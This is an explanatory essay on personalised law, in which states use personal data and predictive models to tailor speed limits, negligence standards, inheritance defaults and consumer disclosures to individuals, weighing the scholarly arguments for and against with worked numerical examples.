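# Legitimacy and alignment problems when AI tailors state rules to individual citizens

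## What it means for a state to tailor its rules to one person

Personalised law means legal rules whose content varies from person to person according to data about that person. Most law instead applies the same rule to everyone in a stated class, such as all drivers on a road or all adults in a country. Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021) make the fullest case for personalised law in *Personalized Law*, where they propose that the state use personal data and predictive models to fit duties, protections and defaults to each citizen. Endicott and Yeung (2021) reply in *The Death of Law?* that a state which did this widely would be managing people instead of governing them by law. Other scholars would allow it only for a few kinds of rule.

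### Rules, standards and microdirectives

Lawyers often distinguish rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, is set before anyone acts. A standard might require people to drive reasonably and leave a judge to decide afterwards whether they did. Rules are clear but crude. Standards can account for every relevant detail, but people have to act without knowing what the judge will decide, and two judges may decide differently.

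A road junction shows the difference between a standard and a rule. A yield sign works as a standard, since the driver must judge whether the gap in traffic is safe, and a court may judge it again after a crash. A stop sign is a rule, which leaves no doubt about what to do but makes drivers stop even when the junction is empty. A traffic light fits the situation better, and a smart traffic light, which adjusts to sensor data, fits it better still. The smart light's full instructions would be a long list of conditions covering traffic, weather, time of day and the distance to other vehicles, but the driver sees only red or green.

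In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) expect that in much of the law, lawmakers would set a general goal and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple, specific commands. Casey and Niblett call these commands microdirectives. Each citizen would receive the one that fits their situation and the choice they face. In the authors' view, a microdirective would be as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the situation as a standard, so lawmakers would no longer have to trade one quality against the other.

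### Why general rules cover too much and too little

The blood-alcohol limit for drivers illustrates the drawback of applying one precise rule to everyone. Suppose its purpose is to keep dangerously impaired people off the road while leaving everyone else free to drive. Alcohol affects people differently, so a single limit bars some drivers who are still safe (the rule is over-inclusive) and permits others who are not (it is under-inclusive). Any precise general rule has this defect to some degree, because it relies on something easy to measure, here alcohol in the blood, in place of what matters, here impairment.

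Lawmakers could forbid driving when drink has made it "unduly dangerous" instead of setting an alcohol limit. Endicott and Yeung point out that this wording would match the law's purpose perfectly in principle but work badly. Police officers and courts would have to assess impairment case by case, which leaves much room for arbitrary decisions and disputes. Officials can apply a breathalyser limit more consistently, but it does little to help a driver decide whether to have another glass. A speed limit guides drivers better because they can read it off a sign and adjust their speed. Rules can be good at matching their purpose, guiding citizens or restraining officials, and lawmakers often have to give up some of one to get more of another.

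Under a personalised rule, a system that measured how each person was actually driving could tell a particular driver when to stop. Ben-Shahar and Porat call the gain the precision benefit, meaning that the law gets closer to its goal when the rule fits each person instead of the average person. Endicott and Yeung oppose the general programme of personalised law, but they do not think this use is necessarily objectionable.

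### The wet road and the poor driver

Law has always taken some account of context. Ben-Shahar (2022) notes in *What Is Personalized Law?* that drivers must already take greater care on a dark and rainy night, and that a more dangerous product already requires a stronger warning. But legal rules rarely depend on who the person is. His book with Porat calls tailoring to circumstances "contextualization", the old way of making law precise, and tailoring to the person "personalization", the new way.

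Tailoring a rule to circumstances is easy to confuse with tailoring it to a person, because both can produce a number that changes from hour to hour. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* describes a speed limit that varies with the road, the weather and the time of day. This limit is tailored to circumstances, since every driver on the same stretch of wet road gets the same one. The same is true of a smart traffic light, whose signals don't depend on who is driving. Ben-Shahar, interviewed on the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, imagines a car screen showing a limit that depends partly on how well the driver slept, according to a fitness tracker. Two people on the same wet road may then have different limits.

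Many proposals combine the two. *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (University of Chicago Law School, 2022) gives the example of an inexperienced driver navigating a new city in the rain, who would have a lower speed limit than an experienced driver on a familiar route in sunshine.

Some existing rules already take account of facts about the individual. Driving examiners assess each candidate's skill, though they apply the same criteria to everyone. Voting eligibility can depend on a single fact about a person, such as their age. The recent proposals would use many facts about each person and a statistical model to weigh them.

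### From objective to appeal

Advocates most often use the example of a personal speed limit, which is simple enough to show from start to finish how such a rule would come about.

Lawmakers begin with the objective, meaning the stated goal, with weights for its parts, that the model is built to advance. With an ordinary speed limit they can skip this. A limit of 55 might serve safety, quick travel or cleaner air, and nobody has to say how much each one counts. A model needs the answer in numbers. Take an objective with only two parts, crashes and travel time. For a driver whose data are *x*, the limit is the speed *v* that makes this sum as small as possible:

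*a* × (predicted crash harm at speed *v*, given *x*) + *b* × (travel time at speed *v*)

If *b* is zero, the best speed is zero, because a car is safest when it isn't moving. Any sensible limit therefore depends on a judgement about how much safety to give up for how much time, and no amount of data can provide that judgement. The weights *a* and *b* can be the same for the whole population while *x* differs, so a single public goal can produce different limits for different people. In some fields lawmakers may be unable to agree on weights at all. Criminal sentencing is an example, since a sentence chosen to deter can be quite different from one chosen to give offenders what they deserve.

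Next, the state gathers data. In the version Ben-Shahar describes in *Personalized Law and Social Media* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the data would cover a person's preferences, skills, risks, needs and experience. For driving, the tracking records that car insurers already collect are a likely source. A model trained on data from past drivers then uses patterns associated with crashes to estimate the individual driver's risk.

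A person or a formula must then turn that estimated probability into a command and set how finely it varies between people. Ben-Shahar allows for crude schemes with "high", "medium" and "low" limits as well as a continuous scale on which each person has their own limit. The state must also decide whether an official reviews the result or the system issues it directly.

The driver then has to know their personal speed limit, which a dashboard display could show. For law in general, Endicott and Yeung imagine a phone app, a "legal satnav", that would report a person's legal position as it changed.

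Enforcement gets harder in one respect, because a police officer who sees a car doing 60 cannot tell whether its driver is breaking the law without looking up that driver's limit. Other road users cannot tell either. Automated enforcement would avoid this problem. *AI and Microdirectives*, by Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney on Schneier on Security, describes a future in which the system that issues a directive also records that someone ignored it, and prosecutors use the record as evidence. Speed cameras already do a simpler version of this. The citation goes to the car's owner, who is presumed guilty unless they name another driver.

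The last stage is the appeal, if there is one. A driver might say that the data were wrong (a brother had the car that month), that the data were right but the prediction was poor, or that the rule gave too much weight to other people's time. Wrong data are much the easiest of these problems to correct. Schneier and Penney cite breathalysers as a warning. Defendants in the United States have struggled to get access to the devices and their source code, and the few court orders for disclosure have usually followed years of expensive litigation. A model of driving risk would be far harder to examine than a breathalyser, which estimates one chemical quantity.

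### A duty, a benefit and a default

The speed limit is a duty, since dangerous drivers would have to go slower. A state could use the same method to grant benefits. Many legal systems let consumers cancel certain purchases within a fixed period, and Ben-Shahar suggests a longer period for buyers who are poorer, less educated or more prone to mistakes. A benefit of this kind usually burdens someone else, in this case a seller who must wait longer to be sure of the sale.

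A default rule applies unless the person chooses otherwise. The standard example is inheritance without a will. In England and Wales, general rules pass what remains of the estate first to a surviving spouse, then to children and other descendants, then to parents. Under a personalised default, a model would predict how someone with the dead person's characteristics would have divided the estate. Ben-Shahar imagines a government website where people could see their current allocation and how it changes when they have another child, and replace it if they dislike it. A wrong prediction can therefore do less damage here than with a speed limit, at least for people who check.

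### A finer general rule or a separate rule for each person

In one of the short scenes that open Ben-Shahar and Porat's book, David gets a $97 parking ticket. An acquaintance recently paid $39 for one in the same neighbourhood, and David concludes that the man must earn much less than he does.

In *Law is Impersonal*, Endicott (2022) fully supports this if it can be done effectively, and denies that it gives each person their own law. Suppose drivers in an upper income band pay two and a half times the basic fine for the offence. Anyone can state that rule, and it applies in the same terms to every driver. David's fine differs from his acquaintance's because their incomes differ. Endicott calls the result a better general rule.

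Day fines are an older practice of the same sort, and they don't need a predictive model. They set the penalty as a share of the offender's daily income. Finland uses them for traffic offences. If an offence costs half a day's income, someone who earns $100 a day pays $50 and someone who earns $1,000 pays $500.

Endicott's clearest example of the contrast is taxation. A poll tax charges everyone the same sum. The United Kingdom's income tax distinguishes between people far more finely, through progressive rates, personal allowances and relief for things like pension contributions and gifts to charity. He thinks it is so much better than a poll tax that it easily justifies the extra cost and scope for fraud. A tax could instead be based on a model's estimate of what a person can afford, drawn from their spending and other financial behaviour. This might track ability to pay more closely than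 income does. But nobody could give the taxpayer any rationale for the bill except that the machine had produced it, and for Endicott such a tax would no longer be tax law.

Endicott's distinction between day fines and the affordability tax seems to rest on whether people can understand the formula and the reason for it, which is a matter of degree. The number of different outcomes doesn't separate them, since day fines can also produce a different sum for almost every offender. A defender of the tax could fairly say that a model, too, is a single formula applied to everyone alike. Endicott partly accepts this, allowing that one general norm might survive, the one "giving force to the particular commands of the machine". But a citizen who knew that norm would still not know what they owed or why. Even a crude scheme can fail this test. Three speed limits are easy to understand, but if an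 opaque model decides which drivers get which limit, a driver in the lowest group is no better informed than the taxpayer.

Hellgardt (2026), in *Ethical Perspectives on Personalized Law*, similarly distinguishes rules made for each individual from what he calls "granular law". A granular norm, such as the income-banded parking fine, divides a broad legal category into many finer ones without giving each person a separate rule. The distinction matters for judging Ben-Shahar and Porat's case because they recommend both kinds of rule, and the good record of an income tax is little evidence of how a model-built tax would fare.

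### Legitimacy and the alignment target

Legitimacy here means the state's right to impose a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) links the idea to authority, understood as a right to issue commands. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the state has the right to impose the rule. Either can exist without the other. For example, drivers might happily accept personal speed limits that the state had no right to set.

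The alignment target is whatever an AI system is meant to serve. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes a list of candidates from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. The target could also be the law or a set of principles. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), most present techniques train systems to follow policies written by the company or to satisfy the individual user. Neither is an obvious model for a system that sets speed limits. The driver may want to get to work quickly, but the limit also affects the cyclist in the next lane, who will never use the system.

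## The case for a separate rule for each person

A driver who injures a cyclist must pay compensation if they failed to take reasonable care. Courts judge this by what an ordinary careful person would have done, and mostly ignore whether the driver had slow reflexes or poor eyesight. In *Personalizing Negligence Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016) propose replacing the "reasonable person" with a "reasonable you". Each person would owe the care that makes sense given how much danger they create and how easily they can reduce it. In a separate book, they extend this reasoning to many other kinds of law.

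### The "reasonable you"

In 1837, an English court refused to adjust a legal standard to the individual. The defendant in *Vaughan v. Menlove*, whose poor judgement had led to a fire, asked to be held to a lower standard, but the court said such a standard would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes later gave the more practical reason that nobody could measure a person's powers and limitations precisely enough. Ben-Shahar and Porat think that large data sets are removing this obstacle.

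Courts already make some exceptions. They compare a child with a careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, and they expect more of a specialist doctor than of a general practitioner. But they still compare each person with the average member of a group. Suppose a 65-year-old man driving at 35 miles per hour hits a child who has run into the street after a ball. A court today would ask whether 35 was a reasonable speed for the average driver. A slightly more tailored approach would compare him with other 65-year-olds. Under the "reasonable you" standard, the court would also consider his driving record, his reaction times and how careful he is in the rest of his life, until the standard applied only to him.

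Ben-Shahar and Porat distinguish between a driver's riskiness and skill. Riskiness is how much danger someone creates at a given level of care, so a driver with poor eyesight should go slower. Skill is how easily someone can reduce the danger. If a safety device is hard to operate, it may make sense to require it only of drivers who are good with technical equipment.

The legal scholar Charles Korsmo pointed out an odd consequence of this, which is that if unskilled people owe less care, perhaps unskilled drivers should be free to drive faster than skilled ones. Ben-Shahar and Porat answer that there are many ways to be careful. A driver who can't work the device need not use it, but is more dangerous without it and so must take more care in some other way, such as by driving slowly. Where only one precaution is available, the right standard depends on whether low skill or high risk has the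 larger effect.

Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that insurers can't replace personalized rules by charging dangerous drivers more. A premium reflects what the insurer expects to pay out, which depends on the standard that courts apply. If courts demand only average care, an insurer has no reason to reward a dangerous driver for taking more.

### Two drivers and one standard

An example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose a driver of riskiness *r* takes an amount of care *c*, which prevents harm worth *rc* and costs the driver *c*²/2. Each extra unit of care therefore costs more than the last. The net benefit, *rc* − *c*²/2, is highest when *c* = *r*, where a little more care would cost as much as it saved.

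If one driver has *r* = 2 and another has *r* = 6, a lawmaker who must set the same standard for both does best with *c* = 4.

| Driver | Worth of uniform care (*c* = 4) | Worth of personal care (*c* = *r*) |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *r* = 6 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 16 | 20 |

The precision benefit is 4. Under the uniform standard, the safer driver's care costs 8 and prevents harm worth 8, so it has no net benefit. The more dangerous driver takes too little care.

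The loss from giving someone the wrong standard is (*r* − *c*)²/2, so it grows with the square of the distance. If the two drivers had riskiness 3 and 5, a uniform standard of 4 would still be best, but the precision benefit would fall from 4 to 1. Tailoring is therefore worth much more where people differ widely. The example assumes that the state knows each driver's riskiness exactly and at no cost. Prediction errors would reduce the gain or even reverse it.

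In a similar example from Ben-Shahar and Porat, an accident costs $100, and low, medium and high care cost $6, $16 and $26. At each level of care, a safe driver is half as likely as the average driver to cause an accident, and a risky driver is one and a half times as likely. The combined cost of precautions and expected accidents averages $26 per driver if everyone takes medium care, and $23 if safe drivers take low care and risky drivers take high care. Low care is better than medium only for drivers whose risk is at least about 17 percent below average, and high care is better only for those whose risk is at least 25 percent above it.

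Pedestrians also gain on average in this example, because the chance that a driver causes an accident falls from 10 percent to 7 percent. But the chance falls from 15 percent to 3 percent for a risky driver and rises from 5 percent to 11 percent for a safe one, so the "safe" driver is now the more dangerous of the two.

The authors also point out that some people would adjust their behaviour without a personal rule. A safe driver might ignore the medium standard, take low care and pay for any extra accidents. If courts charged only for the harm that the missing care would have prevented, this would cost the driver $12 instead of $16. Risky drivers have no incentive to adjust, because the uniform standard already requires less care from them than it should. On the paper's figures, the average cost under the uniform standard would then be $24, and the gain from tailoring would shrink from $3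 to $1.

### Who bears the burden

Tailoring by risk makes drivers' burdens less equal, while tailoring by skill makes them more equal. In the dollar example, safe and risky drivers each spend $16 on care under the uniform standard, but $6 and $26 respectively under personal standards. When drivers differ in skill instead, medium care costs a skilled driver $8 and an unskilled driver $24, but under personal standards they spend $13 and $9.

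This matters for an argument that Steel, in *Reasonable You*, thinks the book should emphasize more. Suppose each of us is morally obliged to bear burdens for other people's safety only up to some limit. A standard based only on the burden of care for an ordinary person will then demand too much of some people, and courts could avoid this by considering the burden on the actual person. The argument fits tailoring by skill well but gives much less support to tailoring by risk, which can widen the differences between people's burdens.

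Ben-Shahar and Porat rely on the idea that people who create more danger are more to blame and owe more care to their potential victims. Steel doubts that blame is needed, since someone can owe compensation for breaking a duty without being morally at fault. He also thinks existing law requires this extra care to a greater extent than their book acknowledges. A clumsy person, for example, must already take extra precautions to be as safe as an ordinary careful person.

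Both the invented example and the dollar example treat people's traits as fixed, but a personal rule can give people a reason to change them. An unskilled driver who learned to use the safety device would have to spend $13 on care instead of $9, because the law would then require more of them. Under the uniform standard, the same driver would save $16 by learning. In *Incentive Problems in Personalized Law*, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021) describe a liver patient who drinks to make himself sicker and move up the queue for treatment. A queue based on the date of each request would give him no reason to do so. Tailoring by risk gives better incentives as long as the model measures real danger, since a driver who becomes safer gets a lighter duty.

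### Ages, consumer protections and penalties

A minimum age for driving or buying alcohol has the same weakness as a uniform standard of care, because it uses age in place of maturity and people mature at different rates. Ben-Shahar suggests giving each person a "statutory safety score" that would determine when they could drive, buy alcohol or fly a plane. Licensing offices could use car insurers' methods of classifying risk. A careful 17-year-old might then qualify before a reckless 22-year-old.

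He concedes that personal speed limits would require the state to have a great deal of private data, and asks what that privacy is worth. In an interview with the University of Chicago Law School, he supposed that data-driven rules could cut 40,000 annual road deaths by 30 percent, saving 12,000 lives a year. Although the 30 percent is only a supposition, the example is a fair challenge to anyone who would reject the scheme on privacy grounds without considering the deaths it might prevent.

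The argument for personalizing consumer law is more about who benefits. In the University of Chicago's *Could Personalizing Laws Make Society More Just?*, Ben-Shahar argues that when everyone gets the same protections, the people who need them least benefit from them most. He proposes longer withdrawal periods to correct this.

Porat (2019), in *Personalization of the Law*, makes a somewhat different case for tailoring the right to return goods. He compares a careful shopper who almost never returns anything with a careless one who returns something almost daily. If both pay the same price, the careful shopper subsidises the careless one. Porat would tailor the price along with the right, so that each pays for the protection they receive. This seems fair if people who return goods often are merely careless. But if they do so because they are poor or easily misled, tailored prices would charge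 them for the extra protection that Ben-Shahar wants them to have. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the aim is to help weaker buyers or to end the subsidy.

In criminal law, the book would deter crime by raising penalties for offenders who are less likely to get caught or stand to gain more from the crime. A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of punishment.

### Why cheap prediction would change the form of law

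Tailored rules may be much better than general ones, but they take more work to make, which is the usual explanation for why lawmakers haven't always used them. To write a precise law in advance, someone has to work out which facts matter in every situation and then explain the result to everyone it affects. A general rule saves most of this work by ignoring most of the facts. A standard leaves the work to the courts, which only have to settle the disputes that arise.

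Casey and Niblett think microdirectives could displace rules and standards because they expect technology to make it easy to work out what the law requires and to tell people. Machines could use prediction to work out what a law's goal requires in far more situations than a legislature could consider, and people would not have to read the full catalogue of commands. Once both tasks are easy enough, a crude rule no longer saves much effort, and there is little reason to leave people guessing under a vague standard. The state would also commit itself before anyone acted, which would make it harder for an official to decide what the law required after seeing who had broken it.

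The forecast is strongest where cost is the reason for a general rule, but some general rules have other reasons. Steel gives the example of someone who grows rare orchids and loses them to smoke from a neighbour's barbecue. The grower has no claim in English law, even if the neighbour knew about the orchids. Better information would not change this, because the rule is meant to stop one person's unusual sensitivity from determining what their neighbours may do.

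### Precision in pursuit of what?

Ben-Shahar writes that personalised law "could advance any goal of any law". Consumer protections could go to those who need them most, safety duties to those who can best prevent harm, and punishments could reflect how blameworthy each offender is. A lawmaker who can choose each person's rule separately can still choose the same rule for everyone. With perfect information and no extra costs, tailored rules should therefore serve any goal at least as well as a uniform rule, unless the goal itself requires people to live under a common rule.

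Eidenmueller (2022), in *Why Personalized Law?*, objects that precision alone is no reason to tailor the law, because a state can be precise in pursuit of any goal. He thinks the best justification is welfarism, which judges rules only by their effect on people's well-being. Its utilitarian form aims to make total well-being as large as possible. Welfarism suits personalised law because both start from the individual. But Eidenmueller considers welfarism highly problematic, and he warns that a state that used this technology to pursue it to the limit would become a "totalitarian dystopia". He would give personalised law a limited role and have states concentrate on controlling how powerful companies personalise their treatment of people.

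The two-driver example supports the objection. Comparing the totals of 16 and 20 makes sense only if a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another. Under personal standards, the more dangerous driver spends 18 on care instead of 8, and other road users get most of the benefit. If the goal were for both drivers to spend the same amount, the uniform standard would already meet it, and the precision benefit would be zero.

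Ben-Shahar made his claim about "any goal" five months after Eidenmueller summarised his objection on the same Oxford blog. He doesn't mention Eidenmueller, but in effect he answers him by saying that tailoring is a method and lawmakers can choose what to use it for. He takes the same view of China's social credit system in the University of Chicago interview. He thinks the problem there is the goal of obedience to the Communist Party, not the use of personal data itself. He would like guarantees that a personalised system would serve the goals of a liberal democracy, but he doesn't say what they would be.

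This answer succeeds in part. Someone who cares about equal punishment and not at all about total welfare could still support income-based fines. But "any goal of any law" is too broad. Mayson (2022) argues in *But What Is Personalized Law?* that tailoring shifts the law from prescribing specific conduct to prescribing a social outcome, such as a certain level of risk. Some laws are hard to restate as outcomes. Perjury law, for example, forbids a witness to lie under oath, whether or not the lie would do much harm. Mayson also worries that people may lose the shared experience of following the same rules. In *Tailoring ex Machina*, Klass (2022) doubts that lawmakers know enough to fix a law's goals and weights in advance, as a model requires. A safer claim is that tailoring can serve goals that lawmakers can state as outcomes and measure for each person. These include goals other than welfare,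 but a good deal of law has goals that don't fit this description.

### Limits the authors accept

Ben-Shahar sets three limits on personalised law. It is a poor fit for constitutional rights, because they are worth far more to society than to the person who holds them. For example, society benefits from everyone having free speech, including people who seldom use it. (Eidenmueller nevertheless lists voting rights among the things the book says the state could personalise.) Laws on reputation, family life or mental health are also hard to tailor, because the relevant facts are sensitive and difficult to verify. The third limit is that the state must not label people "more dangerous" merely because of how discriminatory policies have treated them. Ben-Shahar thinks tailoring could instead favour people who have faced greater hardship, and he denies that different rules are in themselves unequal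 treatment.

Porat told the University of Chicago Law School that any introduction of personalized rules should be gradual, starting in areas where data about the differences between people are especially reliable and relevant.

Ben-Shahar has since become more doubtful about using social media data. The book argued that this data could help the state tailor rules, because what people post, like and buy reveals so much about them. In his 2023 Verfassungsblog essay, he calls this argument "a bit hasty". People often check their feeds for thirty seconds in an elevator and react without thinking. A model trained on those reactions would capture their impulses, which may be quite different from what they would want on reflection.

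He still sees a use for such data in laws about "fast" decisions. Someone who is rash online may also be rash when driving or shopping, so the data could help set standards of care for drivers or cooling-off periods for shoppers. Its usefulness depends on how strong the correlation is, and he accepts that insurers' tracking data would be a better guide to driving. He thinks social media data would be useless for "slow" decisions, such as taking out a mortgage, buying insurance or writing a will. He writes that it would be silly to use someone's Facebook friends to predict how they would divide their estate. To predict that, a state would need evidence of considered choices, such as the wills that similar people have written.

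## The case for tailoring only some rules, such as defaults and disclosures

*Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (Porat and Strahilevitz, 2014) concentrates on default rules and on disclosures, which are the facts and warnings that the law requires firms or the state to give people. It also proposes a way to collect considered choices on a large scale. Tailored defaults and disclosures are easier to defend than a personal speed limit, because people can reject a default or ask for fuller information. A lawmaker could therefore tailor these rules and leave most duties as they are.

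### Predicting a missing will

The law on dying without a will generally treats husbands and wives alike, but they tend to want their property divided differently. In the research that Porat and Strahilevitz cite, 55 percent of married fathers left everything to their spouse, compared with 34 percent of married mothers. One explanation is that widowers are more likely to remarry and spend the money on a second family.

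A default that differed by sex would fit these wishes only slightly better. Suppose the law can either give the spouse everything or divide the estate in some other way. Suppose also that equal numbers of mothers and fathers die without wills, and that they want the same things as those who make wills. The best uniform default is then a divided estate, which suits 45 percent of the men and 66 percent of the women, or 55.5 percent overall. A law that gave everything to the spouse only when the husband died first would suit 60.5 percent. About four in ten estates would still be distributed against the parent's wishes, and the true figure would be higher because there are many ways to divide an estate.

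Porat and Strahilevitz would therefore use many more facts, such as wealth, health, occupation and the ages of any children. In the most ambitious version of their proposal, the government would pay about a million Americans ("guinea pigs", in their term) to make careful choices about legal terms. An agency such as the Census Bureau could run the survey. Participants would get detailed information and plenty of time, because the aim is to record decisions that most people never make carefully.

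The agency would then link each participant's choices to data about their characteristics and behaviour, including what they buy, and group similar people together. When someone outside the sample died without a will, a court would find the participants most like them and divide the estate as those participants had chosen in their wills. Netflix used a similar method to predict how much a customer would like a film, based on the ratings of customers with similar tastes. The other 314 million Americans would get a personalised default without answering any questions.

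People could also refuse a personalised default by writing a will or choosing the uniform rule, and they could see their profile and ask for changes. The two sides of a contract could agree to use the defaults that would apply to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Porat and Strahilevitz are open to a more cautious version in which everyone starts with the uniform rule and only those who ask for a personalised one receive it.

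The method relies on the assumption that people without wills want much the same as similar people with wills. Porat and Strahilevitz say that researchers should test this, since people who die without wills tend to be poorer and younger. Paying participants could help by adding people to the sample who would never otherwise have made a will. Porat and Strahilevitz also assume that the dead person's wishes should normally come first, so their method gives no separate weight to the needs of a widow or child who would receive less. Endicott and Yeung object to inferred wills on the more basic ground that a prediction of someone's choice is no substitute for the choice itself.

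### Uniform defaults, required choices and personalised defaults

A state could avoid prediction by making everyone choose. Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, compares this option, which he calls active choosing, with uniform and personalised defaults. He thinks the best option depends on how much effort deciding takes and how much harm a wrong result does.

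A uniform default is usually best when the subject is confusing, people would rather not choose, and their needs are similar. Active choosing is better when people know the subject and want to decide for themselves, especially if their needs differ and officials know little about them. Sunstein thinks a personalised default could combine the advantages of both, since it would allow for people's differences without taking up their time. But the predictions have to be accurate, whoever sets the default has to be trustworthy, and people have to be able to opt out. He also accepts that people learn less when someone else chooses for them. The New Rambler's *Affording Choice*, a review of his later book on the subject, calls him "far too cautious" about using big data.

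To illustrate this comparison with the inheritance figures, suppose a wrongly divided estate counts as a $1,000 loss, and making a will costs $300 in money and effort but always gives the right result.

| Approach | Estates divided wrongly | Average cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Best uniform default | 44.5% | $445 |
| Default that differs by sex | 39.5% | $395 |
| Everyone must make a will | 0% | $300 |
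| Model that is right 80% of the time | 20% | $200, plus the cost of the data |

The default that differs by sex is better than the uniform one, but requiring everyone to write a will is better still. With these invented figures, a model has to be right more than 70 percent of the time to do better than that requirement, even if the data are free. If choosing were harder or mistakes mattered less, a less accurate model would be good enough.

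The table leaves out people who would reject a bad default, but there may not be many of them. Sunstein describes a similar choice that New Jersey and Pennsylvania offered drivers between cheaper car insurance and a fuller right to sue after an accident. About 20 percent of drivers chose the fuller right in New Jersey, where the cheaper policy was the default, while 75 percent kept it in Pennsylvania, where it was included by default. Porat and Strahilevitz cite an American law that lets banks share a customer's financial information unless the customer objects, and only about one in 200 customers objected.

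Sunstein attributes people's tendency to keep defaults partly to inertia and partly to an assumption that whoever set the default had good reasons for it. Defaults are therefore a powerful way to help, or to steer, people who never get round to choosing. The right to opt out is only a modest safeguard against a wrong prediction, because someone who never got round to writing a will may not check a government website either.

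Another of Sunstein's examples raises a difficulty for the guinea-pig survey. He asked about 150 law students to imagine a job with a salary of $120,000. Half of them said how much pay they would give up for two extra weeks of holiday, and their median answer was $6,000. The other half imagined that they already had a legal right to the two weeks, and their median price for waiving it was $13,000. If people's preferences depend this much on where they start, the officials who write the survey will influence the answers, and therefore the defaults everyone else receives.

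These studies are about uniform defaults. They are good evidence that a default has a large effect, but they didn't test whether a model could choose the right one for each person.

### Fewer warnings and finer categories

With disclosures, the problem is that there are too many. Porat and Strahilevitz point out that single men who live alone see warnings about the effects of medicines on pregnant women, and childless pensioners read about small parts that toddlers might swallow. The more warnings there are, the more likely people are to miss the one that matters to them. Under their proposal, survey participants would read the warnings and rate their usefulness, both immediately and several weeks after treatment. Other people would then see the warnings that similar participants had found useful, unless they asked for the full list.

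Tailored disclosures can fail when a person has a need that their profile doesn't reveal. A parent whose own children have no allergies would not see peanut warnings, and would have to ask for them before taking snacks to a kindergarten class. Under the proposal, firms would be liable for careless profiling. But a patient who suffered a very rare side effect that the system had reasonably left out could not claim damages, and would have to rely on social insurance instead.

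Busch's *Implementing Personalized Law* (2019) gives simpler examples that hardly need a model. An online shop could tell customers that a program works on the computer they are using, instead of listing the operating systems it supports. A credit card company that sells travel insurance could prominently warn a customer about excluded countries if her card records show regular trips there. Busch also considers whether a retailer that has worked out that a customer is pregnant should have to warn her about alcohol or raw cheese. He says only that the law could require this, and admits that it may seem "a little bit creepy".

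Germany already has a similar rule. Since 2016, banks have had to offer advice to customers who use more than 75 percent of their agreed overdraft for at least six months. Busch would consider making the rule more precise by taking personality into account. Some research has found that extraverts on low incomes spend more on status goods than introverts do, so a bank might have to offer low-income extraverts advice at 60 percent, or after three months.

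The existing rule is a granular norm, and any customer can check a bank statement to see whether it applies to them. Busch's version would be just as easy to write down but much harder to check, because customers would need to know how the bank had measured their personality. They might also wonder why their bank was looking at their Facebook page, which Busch mentions as a possible data source.

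Busch and De Franceschi (2024) make the general case for finer categories in *Granular legal norms*. Like Casey and Niblett, they expect AI to make much more detailed rules practical, and they think the result could be fairer to individuals without making the law less certain. But they use "granular" for everything from slightly finer categories to fully personalised rules, and their examples include negligence as well as disclosures and inheritance. Their claim about certainty is much more convincing for a rule like the German overdraft test than for one that depends on an opaque profile.

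Some of the evidence for tailored disclosures comes from privacy notices. Busch reports that simplifying these notices has done little to help people understand them, which is a reason to try something else. He also cites Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2017), who asked people how they felt about various kinds of data collection and, after three answers from each person, could predict the rest with 88 percent accuracy. This is encouraging, but the predictions were of survey answers, and a notice tailored in this way might still not improve anyone's decisions. Busch recommends asking users whether the information helped and combining this with randomised trials, so that regulators could find out whether tailored notices work.

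### Where to draw the line

Klass thinks that whether tailoring is desirable depends on the type of rule and the type of trait it is tailored to. A rule can impose a duty, grant a privilege (the freedom to do something without breaching a duty) or confer a power (the ability to change legal relations, for instance by making a contract). The trait can be an ability, a propensity or a preference. Klass distinguishes between giving drivers different speed limits because of their personal histories and adapting a private power to the capacities and interests of the person who holds it. The difference may be that the adapted power serves the person whose data the state uses, while the speed limit restricts the driver largely for other people's sake. If Klass is right, success with one kind of tailoring would be weak evidence that another kind would succeed.

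Hellgardt instead sorts laws by what they do. Some provide legal tools, such as property, contracts and marriage, that people couldn't create by themselves. Personalising these would mean offering more choices, such as new types of contract or marriages between more than two people. He sees strong reasons for this because it gives people more ways to pursue their goals, but he worries about the effect on others. For example, a new kind of security for one lender could leave a borrower's existing lenders with fewer assets to claim.

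Other laws regulate, which for Hellgardt means restricting people's freedom in order to achieve a public goal. The state could vary its methods from person to person while keeping the same goal for everyone. To get more young people into work, it might threaten one person with a fine and offer another an extra paid holiday. It could also spend less effort on people who already obey the law, but it would severely restrict the freedom of anyone it identified as a likely offender.

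Hellgardt is most doubtful about tailoring laws that balance one person's interests against another's. He includes speed limits in this group, but also default rules, withdrawal periods and the information that sellers must give before a sale. Other scholars consider the last three among the safest rules to personalise. He argues that a rule tailored to one side ignores the individuality of the other, so tailoring is justified only if it takes account of both.

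Hellgardt argues that the parties to a contract need the same defaults. Defaults save people from negotiating every detail. If each of a shop's customers had a different right to return goods, the shop would have to work out what each customer is entitled to, or it could put one standard clause in all its contracts and make the personalised rights irrelevant. Hellgardt expects the more sophisticated party to use standard terms to get its way. He also thinks weaker protection for sophisticated buyers would leave vulnerable buyers bearing more of the cost.

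Porat and Strahilevitz respond that even if defaults vary between contracts, a court can apply a single rule to both sides of any one contract and consider both sides' characteristics when choosing it. They expect large sellers to know enough about their customers to predict which rule will apply, but concede that customers usually know much less about sellers.

Porat and Strahilevitz's example of rented housing shows why this matters. In most of the United States, a lease includes an implied promise that the home is fit to live in, and in some states the parties can agree to leave it out. Porat and Strahilevitz suggest that a court could decide whether a tenant gets the promise by comparing their spending with that of people on similar incomes. A tenant who often stays in nice hotels would get it, and one who regularly accepts lower quality to save money would not. They present these links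 between spending and preferred lease terms as hypotheses for researchers to test. If courts adopted the idea, a thrifty tenant might find out only when plaster fell from the ceiling that they had lost the protection because of their shopping habits, without ever knowingly giving it up.

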